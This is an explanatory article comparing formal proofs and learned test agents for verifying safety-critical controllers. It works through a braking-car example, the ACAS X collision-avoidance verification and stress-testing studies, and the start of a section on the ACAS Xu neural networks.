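# Formal verification combined with learned test agents for safety-critical AI: what has been achieved and where it falls short

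## Proving a controller safe and searching for its failures

A control system is safety-critical when its errors can injure people or destroy property, as with aircraft collision-avoidance computers, automated cars and insulin pumps. Engineers check such systems in two broad ways before anyone relies on them. Formal verification proves mathematically that every behaviour of a model of the system meets a stated requirement. Simulation testing runs the system through particular situations and looks for one in which it fails. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have increasingly used programs to choose those situations by learning from earlier runs which ones cause problems.

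People use both proofs and tests on the same system because a proof covers every case but only in a model, while a test covers a single case but often in something much closer to the real machine. The combined results can be hard to interpret because a controller with a valid safety proof can still crash in a test.

Safety standards have tended to favour proof. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reported that IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, highly recommends formal methods when the required integrity level is high. The edition then in force did not recommend AI techniques, so there was no established way for a neural-network controller to comply with it.

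### Closed loops, specifications and counterexamples

A controller is the component that chooses a system's actions from its measurements. Some controllers are written by hand and some are produced by an optimisation. Others are learned from data or by trial and error, usually as neural networks. The controller sends a command, the physical system moves, and sensors measure the new situation, which the controller uses to choose the next command. Engineers call the controller, physical system and environment together the closed loop. Influences from outside the loop, such as wind, sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers, are called disturbances.

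Safety is a property of the loop formed by a controller and its surroundings, because the same decision can work in one situation and fail in another. Braking at full force is useless with only 10 metres of clear road, even if it would be fine with 60. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) likewise argue that when a car hits a pedestrian, the failure results from a sequence of interactions, so the analysis has to cover the car and its surroundings together.

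A specification is the property the system must satisfy, stated precisely enough for a program to check. Specifications are usually written in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic ("and", "or", "not") with operators for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic applies these operators to measured quantities like distance and speed. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a specification that two aircraft must never have a near mid-air collision, defined as being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

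A counterexample is a concrete input or run that violates the specification. One counterexample is enough to refute a safety property, which is a claim that some bad event never happens. A finite run can't refute a claim that a good event will eventually happen, because the event could still happen later. Work on learned testing therefore concentrates on safety properties.

### What a proof takes in and what it guarantees

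A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe. A sound verifier can still fail to prove that a safe model is safe, and practical verifiers often do. Soundness also concerns only the model, and no verifier checks whether the model resembles the machine.

Theorem proving derives the specification from a description of the system by rules of logic. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) explains the method using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera takes a single formula of the form init → [(ctrl; plant)*] req, which means that from any starting state satisfying init, req holds after any number of rounds in which the controller decides and the physics then runs. The paper's running example is a car that must not pass a stop sign at position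 S. Since the rounds can repeat forever, the prover cannot step through them. It relies instead on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after a round if it held before, and implies the requirement. For a car at position p with speed v and braking deceleration B, the invariant is p + v²/(2B) ≤ S, which means that the car can still stop without passing the sign. This leaves a statement about real numbers, which an algorithm can decide.

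A completed proof covers every speed and braking force that the starting conditions permit, over unlimited time, because its symbols stand for all those values. A failed attempt is much less informative, because the property may be false or the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists. KeYmaera can sometimes produce a counterexample. For a draft of the stop-sign model with no restriction on acceleration, it found a case in which a car starts 23 units before the sign at a speed of 986, accelerates for a tenth of a time unit and ends up 75.79 units past the sign. This counterexample is valid because the starting conditions don't limit speed, but it is unlikely to matter on a real road.

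A model checker takes a finite list of states, the possible transitions between them and a temporal-logic formula. It explores every execution of that model and either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or returns a trace that violates it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). Continuous quantities must first be divided into a finite number of ranges, and the guarantee covers the resulting discrete model.

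Probabilistic model checking extends model checking to systems with random behavior. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process, they also depend on which action is chosen in that state. The checker can then compute, for example, the highest probability of a collision over all possible ways of choosing actions, or the expected value of a quantity such as power consumption. These results are only as accurate as the probabilities entered into the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) names PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the mature general-purpose tools, and classifies roughly 400 application papers from PRISM's bibliography alone.

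Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can enter, given a set of starting states, the equations of motion, a range for each disturbance and usually a time limit. Suppose a car is travelling at 19 to 21 m/s and its brakes slow it at 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². Its stopping distance is then between 32.8 and 49 metres, so it can't reach an obstacle 50 metres away. For more complicated dynamics the exact set can't be computed, so tools compute a larger set that encloses it. If the larger set misses the unsafe region, the model is safe up to the time limit. If it overlaps the unsafe region, the overlap may consist entirely of states the system never enters, so a person has to inspect it. Researchers still hold competitions for tools that handle nonlinear dynamics, and the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) on that category covers five tools on seven benchmark problems,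 including three problems with discrete switching.

### Searching for a counterexample

Falsification searches for a counterexample by optimisation or learning, without trying to cover every case. It needs only a simulator that accepts disturbances and returns what happened, so the program under test can stay a black box.

Blind search is wasteful, so falsification tools score each run by how close it came to failure. The robustness value is such a score: positive when the run satisfies the specification, negative when it violates it, and larger in size the further the run is from the border. For "always the distance exceeds d" the rule is

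ρ = minimum over all times t of (distance(t) − d).

"Always" takes the lowest value over time, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. For the aviation rule above, the score at each instant is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), and the score of the run is the lowest of these. Two aircraft 800 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically score 300 at that instant, because the horizontal distance alone satisfies the rule. The example also shows a weakness that Corso and colleagues point out: quantities with large numerical ranges can dominate the score, and a search guided by the score may neglect the others.

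A test agent is a program that chooses the disturbances, or the behaviour of other actors, during a test. The crudest way to generate tests is random sampling, which makes no use of earlier runs. Another way is to write the agents by hand. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) programmed agents that respond to what they perceive in a simulated road scene. These agents produced twice as many effective tests as pseudo-random generation, where an effective test is one that creates the situation in which the safety rule applies. However, hand-written agents cause only the kinds of trouble that their programmer thought of.

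Learned test agents adapt their choices to the results so far. The usual framework is again the Markov decision process, this time with the disturbances as the actions. The process now also has a reward for each step and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards. A low robustness value earns a high reward. Reinforcement learning is the family of algorithms that find, by repeated trial, a policy (a rule from states to actions) with a high expected total reward. One common variety keeps an estimate Q(s, x) of the total reward that follows if the agent applies disturbance x in state s and chooses well afterwards. After each simulated step it moves this estimate towards

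r + γ · max Q(s′, x′),

where r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor, s′ the new state and the maximum runs over the disturbances x′ available there. Most of the time the agent applies the disturbance with the highest estimate, and now and then a random one, so that it keeps exploring. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network holds the estimates. An early application to robustness values is *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

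A probabilistic model checker needs the states and transition probabilities of the process written out, while a reinforcement learner only needs to be able to run the process. Reinforcement learning can therefore work with simulators that no model checker could handle, but it doesn't provide the model checker's guarantee. Corso and colleagues warn that it can also need many simulations and that its training procedures are sometimes brittle, compared with simpler methods that optimise a whole sequence of disturbances at once. It has an advantage in long scenarios, where a rule for reacting to the current state can be easier to find than a complete sequence of disturbances.

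Searching for any failure may also be the wrong goal, because it can turn up crashes that no controller could prevent, such as one where an oncoming car swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing, the method of Lee and colleagues, therefore rewards likely disturbances and looks for the most probable path to a failure.

### A braking car, proved safe and then crashed

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² stops in v²/2B = 400/10 = 40 metres. A stationary obstacle appears 45 metres ahead, and the controller's only rule is to brake at once. The specification is that the gap always stays above zero. If the brakes act instantly, the car stops with 5 metres to spare, and the proof takes one line of algebra.

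Now suppose a test agent can delay the brakes by up to half a second, and the simulator lets the car continue through the obstacle so that any overshoot can be measured as a negative robustness value. During a delay of τ seconds the car covers 20τ metres at full speed, so the robustness value is 45 − 40 − 20τ, or 5 − 20τ. It falls from 5 with no delay to 3 at 0.1 seconds and 1 at 0.2 seconds. Any delay beyond 0.25 seconds causes a crash. At half a second the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. Each increase in delay improves the agent's reward, which guides the search towards a crash. There is little need for reinforcement learning when the search has only one unknown, but it becomes useful when the delay can change from one control cycle to the next, the road is wet in places and the obstacle is another driver.

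Nothing was wrong with the proof. Its assumption, instant reaction, was false of the car. Quesel and colleagues are frank about this: controllers that react the moment a boundary is crossed make for easier proofs, but they are "difficult (if not impossible) to implement", since the sensors would have to measure without any gap in time. Their remedy is to put the delay into the model. If the controller may wait up to ε seconds between decisions, and the car may accelerate at up to A in the meantime, the required gap becomes

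v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With ε = 0.5 and A = 0, this gives the 50 metres that the test agent found. With A = 2 m/s², it gives 54.35 metres. The search also relied on an assumption, because it covered only the disturbances on its permitted list. An agent that can only delay the brakes finds no crash at a gap of 52 metres, but a car whose controller accelerated just before the delay would crash there.

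No fixed safety margin is enough for all speeds and delays. A five-metre margin covers a delay of a quarter of a second at 20 m/s, but only an eighth of a second at 40 m/s.

A safety proof can rest on false assumptions about the physics as well as about the controller. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. Their first model lets the equations of motion run only while the speed is at or below the limit. The controller can be proved safe in this model, but so can one that only accelerates, because the model contains no states above the limit. A single run in a simulator without that restriction would show the second controller exceeding the limit. Perhaps the best reason to test a system that already has a proof is that the test need not rest on the same false assumptions.

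### Why both methods run out of room

Proofs become harder as the number of states or cases grows. Dividing each of six quantities into 20 intervals gives a model checker 64 million boxes, and ten quantities give about ten trillion. Theorem provers use symbols to handle infinitely many states at once, but the algorithm that decides the final arithmetic has a worst-case running time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables, and no algorithm can decide reachability for hybrid systems in general. People therefore simplify their models. A realistic formula for braking involves torque, mass, static friction, rolling friction and air drag, but Quesel and colleagues replace it with an unknown deceleration between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum, which adds one variable. This is sound as long as the real brakes stay within that range. Other simplifications are riskier, and Lee and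 colleagues note that applications often verify only a subset of the system.

A learned component makes a controller harder to prove safe, since each unit of a neural network adds cases to the proof. Verifiers for small networks exist, but Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for these verifiers and would need black-box testing.

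Failures are harder to find by search when they are rare or when scenarios are long. If a failure occurs in one run out of a million, random sampling needs about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. If a scenario has 50 steps and five possible disturbances at each, there are about 10³⁵ different sequences. A learned agent can try only a tiny fraction of these and relies on the score to guide it towards the ones that cause failures. When nearly all runs score alike and the failure occurs only within a small group of similar sequences, the agent has little to learn from.

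*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most severe or the most likely, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. A search that finds no failures does not prove the controller safe. The 2018 paper on deep reinforcement learning acknowledges this, but holds that such a result suggests correctness "to some extent". How strongly it does so depends on how good the search was, which is rarely easy to establish.

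### Ways of joining proof and search

The loosest way to combine proof and search is to apply them separately to the same system and have people compare the results. Different teams did this with ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The proof and the search usually use different models of the system, so a disagreement between their results can come from an error in the controller or a difference between the models, and someone has to find out which.

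Search can also come before proof. If a design is unsafe, a few thousand simulations might reveal the bug with much less effort than a proof attempt, so it makes sense to search for failures first and start proving once the search stops finding them.

When the controller is learned, counterexamples can be used to train it further. A search or a verifier finds a state from which the controller breaks the specification, the training procedure adds that state to its examples, and the cycle repeats until the verifier accepts the controller. If the verifier is sound, its acceptance proves that the controller meets the specification in the model. If training instead stops when a search finds no more counterexamples, the controller may still have failures that the search missed.

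The remaining arrangement suits systems whose internal workings are unavailable or too complicated to write down. A learning algorithm builds a small model from observed runs, and a model checker examines that model. If the checker returns a counterexample, engineers replay it on the actual system. The same failure confirms a real fault, while a safe run shows that the learned model is wrong and helps to correct it. If the checker finds no violation, the guarantee covers only the learned model, so engineers still have to test for places where the system behaves differently.

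## ACAS X: a proof and a learned search applied to the same collision-avoidance system

ACAS X, the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System, is an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes dangerously close, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which entered service in 1993 and is mandatory on large passenger aircraft. Both systems are a last resort for the rare cases when controllers and pilots have not kept two aircraft apart.

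The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical instructions, called advisories. These range from mild ones, such as "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet per minute", to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more". When the pilot doesn't need to do anything, the output is "clear of conflict". The aircraft carrying the system is called the own aircraft, and the one it has to avoid is called the intruder.

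While the FAA was still developing ACAS X, one group of researchers proved theorems about its advice and another used reinforcement learning to search for encounters in which it failed. Both groups studied Run 13, a prototype of the airliner version. Ryan Gardner of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory co-wrote both studies.

### A table of scores

TCAS follows rules that its designers worked out from the geometry of flight paths. The ACAS X designers instead modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, with probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. They attached a large penalty to a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and a small penalty to each advisory, since needless alerts distract pilots. An optimisation program then calculated the expected result of each advisory in each situation on a grid.

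The result is a table of scores. In flight, the software interpolates between the grid points around the current situation and picks the advisory with the best score. It also applies corrections, known as online scores, for factors outside the table, such as nearness to the ground and coordination with another aircraft's ACAS X. None of this uses a neural network, although researchers later trained networks to approximate such tables using less memory.

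The grid for Run 13 of ACAS X has 101 horizontal distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles of approach, 45 differences in altitude, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 33 states of the previous advisory. That makes 648,591,384,375 points, too many to check by hand. ACAS X also cannot prevent every collision, because two aircraft that meet head-on at the same altitude may have no time left to manoeuvre. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) therefore sets out to find where the advice is provably safe, and where it is not even though better advice was available.

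### Safe regions and the theorem about them

The researchers first worked out a safe region for each advisory without using the ACAS X table. A safe region is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near mid-air collision.

Suppose the own aircraft is flying level and the pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The slowest climb that complies with the advisory reaches full speed after 3.1 seconds, when the aircraft has gained 39 feet. From then on, its height above its original altitude is about 25t − 39 feet, where t is the number of seconds since the climb began. If the pilot complies, the aircraft is always on this path or above it. If the intruder is flying level at the own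 aircraft's original altitude, the own aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above it. The encounter is safe if the intruder takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally.

For a climb advisory in general, the intruder is in the safe region if at every future time t

|r − r_v·t| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100,

where r is the horizontal distance now, r_v the closing speed, h the intruder's height relative to the own aircraft's starting altitude (adjusted for the intruder's own vertical motion), and H(t) the height of the laziest obedient climb, adjusted in the same way. The condition for a descent is the mirror image.

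Pilots take time to react, and until they do, the model allows the aircraft to accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity. With a three-second delay, the pilot in the example might push the nose down before starting to climb, which would increase the time needed to clear the intruder from 5.6 seconds to about 17.

KeYmaera's formulas belong to differential dynamic logic, which extends ordinary logic with programs that can contain differential equations and free choices. A requirement counts as proved only if it holds however the choices fall. In the ACAS X model, each round begins with a choice between keeping the current advisory and switching to any other whose safe region contains the present situation. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that obeys the advisory, and the aircraft move according to

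r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a,

where h is now the current height difference, v is the own aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder, and a is its acceleration. The rounds can repeat for ever. Using KeYmaera, Jeannin and colleagues proved that if the encounter starts in the safe region of the first advisory, no near mid-air collision can follow. Speeds, accelerations and the size of the protected volume are all symbols in the proof, so the theorem also applies to later versions of ACAS X.

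The safety condition above refers to every future moment, which makes it awkward to evaluate billions of times. The researchers therefore worked out the boundary of each safe region by hand, as a sequence of parabolas and straight lines, and proved in KeYmaera that this description is equivalent to the original condition. They could then check an advisory with only a few inequalities about the current situation.

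### Comparing the theorem with the table

The theorem applies to a hypothetical system that gives only advice from the safe regions. To see how closely Run 13 matches this system, Jeannin and colleagues checked the table's advisory at every grid point against the condition.

With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7 per cent of the points were either safe or had no advisory that would have met the condition. At the remaining 2.3 per cent, just over 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed the condition but another advisory met it. The researchers counted only these as counterexamples. With no delay, the share was slightly higher, at 2.4 per cent, because a point counts as a counterexample only if a provably safe alternative exists, and a quicker pilot has more such alternatives.

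The 97.7 per cent figure is a share of grid points, so it does not measure how often ACAS X handles an encounter safely. It includes points at which no available advice was provably safe. It also gives every point equal weight, although the designers spaced the points more closely where danger is greater, and some of the situations hardly ever occur. The percentage depends on which points are included. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison using only the points where no earlier advisory was in force, about 196 billion of them. They again found about 15 billion counterexamples, between 7 and 8 per cent of those points.

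The 2015 result depends on several assumptions:

- ACAS X knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and the intruder's vertical speed is constant too.
- There is one intruder, and it has no collision-avoidance system.
- The pilot obeys, within the assumed delay and with at least the assumed acceleration.
- The advice comes from the score table alone, without online scores.

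Jeannin and colleagues justify assuming straight flight paths by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so a collision-avoidance system should at least handle that case.

The comparison also leaves out the states between grid points. Because the software interpolates, an advisory can score best in the middle of a grid cell without scoring best at any corner. The 2016 paper acknowledges this limit and describes the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The theorem is therefore proved, but its connection to ACAS X rests on a very large test.

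### An advisory that caused a collision

In one of the 2015 counterexamples, the intruder is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet above the own aircraft. The horizontal distance is shrinking by 180 feet per second. The own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second, and the intruder is descending at the same rate.

If both pilots carry on, the aircraft pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. They meet horizontally after about 22 seconds, but by then the own aircraft is more than 1,000 feet above the intruder, so neither pilot needs to act.

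Run 13's table gives the advisory "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off in about six seconds, after climbing another 155 feet. The intruder keeps descending and after 22 seconds is 89 feet above the own aircraft's starting altitude. The vertical gap is then about 66 feet, so the advisory has turned a safe crossing into a near mid-air collision.

The researchers inspected the table and found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. The development team began improving that estimate. This is a good result for formal verification, but other methods could also have produced it. The 2016 paper presents a very similar "do not climb" encounter and reports that the ACAS X team had discovered the same behaviour independently, through simulation. The comparison had the advantage of covering the whole grid and identifying a safe alternative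 to each bad advisory.

### False alarms and what became of them

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are not faults in ACAS X, mainly because the 2015 safety condition requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. But ACAS X can issue new advice every second. It often starts with a mild advisory, or none, and strengthens it only if the danger persists, to spare pilots many needless manoeuvres. The mild advisory fails the condition even when a stronger one would follow in time.

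Some counterexamples arise because the analysis assumes worst-case pilot behavior. In another "do not climb" case, the collision happens only if the pilot climbs harder for three seconds before obeying. An advisory that fails the condition may still be safe, because the calculation is conservative.

In 2015 the researchers proposed turning the counterexamples into simulation tests. Jeannin and colleagues reported in 2016 that many counterexamples had become test encounters for the full ACAS X system, and that the system resolved many of them by issuing further advisories. They don't give numbers, so it is unclear how many encounters the system failed to resolve.

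The tests also led to a better theorem. The 2016 paper introduces "safeable" advisories, which need not stay safe forever as long as a later advisory can still keep the aircraft safe. An advisory fails this test only if it leaves no such later advisory when a different first advisory would have left one. The researchers checked all 648 billion points under 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines with 48 processor cores each. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions.

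One of those that remained starts with the intruder 300 feet above and 1,500 feet away. Both aircraft are descending, the intruder at 3,000 feet per minute and the own aircraft at 2,000. Run 13 advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The strongest descent advisory ACAS X can issue later is 2,500 feet per minute, so the own aircraft cannot escape by descending, and by then it is too late to climb. If the first advisory had been "do not descend", a later advisory to climb could still have resolved the encounter. The researchers also turned such cases into short test encounters and gave them to the designers.

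### Searching the full system with a test agent

Lee and colleagues tested the software as a whole rather than examining the table. They obtained a compiled ACAS X program from the FAA and ran a copy on every aircraft in a simulator. Each simulated pilot flew according to a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to radar recordings of US airspace. The test agent could influence how the pilots flew, for example by making an aircraft turn or change its rate of climb. Pilots followed an advisory's vertical instruction perfectly, starting five seconds after it arrived or three seconds after a later change of advice, but the agent could still make the aircraft turn.

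Adaptive stress testing gives the agent one of three rewards:

- log p(x | s) at each step before the end, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in situation s
- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among encounters that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total. If the bonus is large enough, the agent will look first for any failure and then for a likely one. The distance penalty makes failures easier to find. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues described a basic reward that scored every run without a failure as minus infinity. A miss by 600 feet therefore counted the same as a miss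 by five miles, and the agent had no signal that it was getting closer to a failure.

The ACAS X program keeps an internal state that the testers could neither read nor reset. That rules out the usual kind of reinforcement learning, which needs to see the current state. Lee and colleagues instead had the agent choose random seeds, which are numbers that fix the output of a random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the simulator can return to the fifteenth second by starting again and replaying the first fifteen seeds.

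Monte Carlo tree search decides which seeds to try. Each node of the tree stands for the seeds chosen so far, and each branch adds one more. At a node, the algorithm follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c·√(log N / n).

Here Q is the average total reward from that branch onwards, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has taken the branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on the first promising one. Every so often the algorithm adds a new random seed to a node. When it reaches a node that is not yet in the tree, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and uses the outcome to update the averages along the path. In the two-aircraft experiments, it did this 2,000 times for each starting situation and returned the best encounter it found.

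The agent builds a new tree for each encounter's starting situation and uses nothing it learned from earlier encounters.

### What the search found

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft starting situations from a distribution of encounters that were likely to become dangerous. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, while random sampling with the same computing time found none.

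In one of the 18, the aircraft swap altitudes during the five seconds between ACAS X's advisory to climb and the pilot's response. The advisory made sense when ACAS X issued it, but the other aircraft is overhead by the time the pilot starts to climb. ACAS X reverses its advice, but the pilot's delay again makes the response too late, and the near mid-air collision comes 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures involved fast turns combined with steep descents, or pilots who flew hard in the wrong direction before they obeyed. Lee and colleagues thought most of these very unlikely in practice. They say ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more alerts.

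The starting situations were dangerous by design and the agent was steering the aircraft towards a collision, so 18 per cent is not a failure rate for ACAS X. Nor do the other 82 searches show that ACAS X is safe in even one of those situations. The algorithm always returns its highest-scoring encounter, whether or not it contains a collision. If it contains none, a collision may have been impossible from that start, or the search may have missed one among the enormous number of seed sequences it never tried. Tree search converges on the best sequence as the number of runs grows without limit, but 2,000 runs do not guarantee that it will find that sequence.

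With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The most interesting ones exposed a problem in how the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with each aircraft sending a message to each of the others so that the two don't move in the same vertical direction. An aircraft that gets contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In the encounters that exposed the problem, all three aircraft got contradictory messages, then received the same instruction and converged without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

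Differential adaptive stress testing looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. The same seeds drive two simulators, one with ACAS X on board and the other with TCAS. The agent earns a reward when ACAS X fails or comes close to failing, and loses reward when TCAS does. Lee and colleagues used a later ACAS X prototype, Run 15, searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and these came from only 10 starting situations. When they searched instead for encounters in which TCAS fails and ACAS X does not, they found 39 such paths from 22 starting situations.

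In one case, two aircraft were each moving vertically toward the other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they couldn't do so before crossing. It then strengthened the advice in the original direction, which brought them back together. With TCAS, which gave no advisory, the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues connect such failures with ACAS X's late alerts, which spare pilots many unnecessary manoeuvres but leave less time when vertical speeds are high.

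They found it reassuring that the search found more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X. I would not put much weight on 39 against 28, and the comparison of 22 starting situations with 10 is only slightly better evidence, because a search may find one system's failures more easily than the other's. Random simulation provides stronger evidence. On three large sets of simulated encounters, a version of ACAS Xa had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS.

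### What each study covered

The comparison with the table covered every situation on the grid, including ones that a model of ordinary air traffic would almost never generate, and the theorem behind it covered every way a pilot might obey the advice. The comparison could also show whether better advice was available, which the search could not do. In one of the search's three-aircraft encounters, an aircraft is caught between one below and another descending from above, and Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether any advice would have resolved the encounter.

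The search covered the program the FAA had built, including its online scores, coordination messages and revisions to earlier advice. It also covered aircraft that turn and intruders that run their own ACAS X. The 2015 proof could not have revealed the failure with three sets of contradictory messages, because it includes only one intruder and no messages.

Both sets of researchers assumed noise-free measurements and a pilot who follows every advisory, so the agreement between their results doesn't show how the system performs when sensors are noisy or a pilot disregards an advisory. Such dangers are realistic, as in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control had given conflicting instructions.

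No single safety claim combined the proof with the learned search. The proof's counterexamples did become simulation tests, but Lee and colleagues started their searches from models of air traffic instead. A natural way to combine the methods would have been to start the agent from the counterexamples, where the table's advice looked doubtful, and have it search for a likely way for each to end in a collision. Jeannin and colleagues also suggested building the safe regions into ACAS X itself, for instance as a check on its advice in flight.

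Both groups reported their findings to the development team. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe their method as "part of an arsenal of tools the FAA uses" to validate ACAS X, and they say the stress-testing results contributed to the certification case. RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. The proofs and searches described here concern prototypes and models, and are not evidence of how ACAS X performed in service in 2025 or 2026.

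### Manoeuvring intruders and small drones

The assumption that the intruder flies straight was perhaps the most serious limitation of the 2015 proof. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxed it by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. The intruder's pilot may accelerate vertically at any time, up to a limit c, and the pilot receiving the advisories must avoid a collision without knowing what the intruder will do. The proof gives this pilot a winning strategy. If an advisory would need an acceleration of g/4 against an intruder that holds its vertical speed, the pilot accelerates at g/4 + c until the aircraft reaches the advised speed. The relative acceleration is then at least g/4, whatever the intruder does.

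This only works if the own aircraft is the more manoeuvrable of the two. The theorem is also weaker than the 2015 one, which guaranteed that every obedient response to a safe advisory avoids a collision. The game guarantees only that some response does, and a pilot who obeys with the minimum acceleration may not be giving that response. The model with turning intruders allows only a single advisory. In the model that allows a later advisory to correct an earlier one, the intruder manoeuvres only vertically. Checking the proof for that model took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 seconds for the simplest model in the paper.

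Cleaveland and colleagues object that simulations, including differential stress testing, cover a finite number of cases and so permit no conclusions about the infinitely many others. This is right when a search finds no collision, but any collision it does find shows that one can occur in the simulated system, without assuming that the intruder is less manoeuvrable.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, a January 2022 conference paper, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Because the aircraft are smaller, a near collision means coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They replaced the earlier tree search with deep reinforcement learning and report that it performed significantly better. They also argue that the method suits independent testers, because random simulation often needs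 an expert to aim it at likely weaknesses, and experts tend to choose those that people already suspect.

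## ACAS Xu neural networks: proofs about the network and failures of the whole system

ACAS Xu is a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It tells the aircraft to turn left or right, whereas the airliner version tells the pilot to climb or descend. Its designers again calculated a table of scores, which was so large that researchers proposed replacing it with neural networks. The networks are smaller by a factor of 1,000, according to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022).

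These prototype networks have become a standard test for programs that verify neural networks. Most of that work proves facts about the output of a single network. Such proofs don't establish that an aircraft following the networks will avoid collisions, and Bak and Tran found that it doesn't always.

### 45 small networks and ten properties

Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). A network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft using the system, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.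 The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants. The 45 networks together have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

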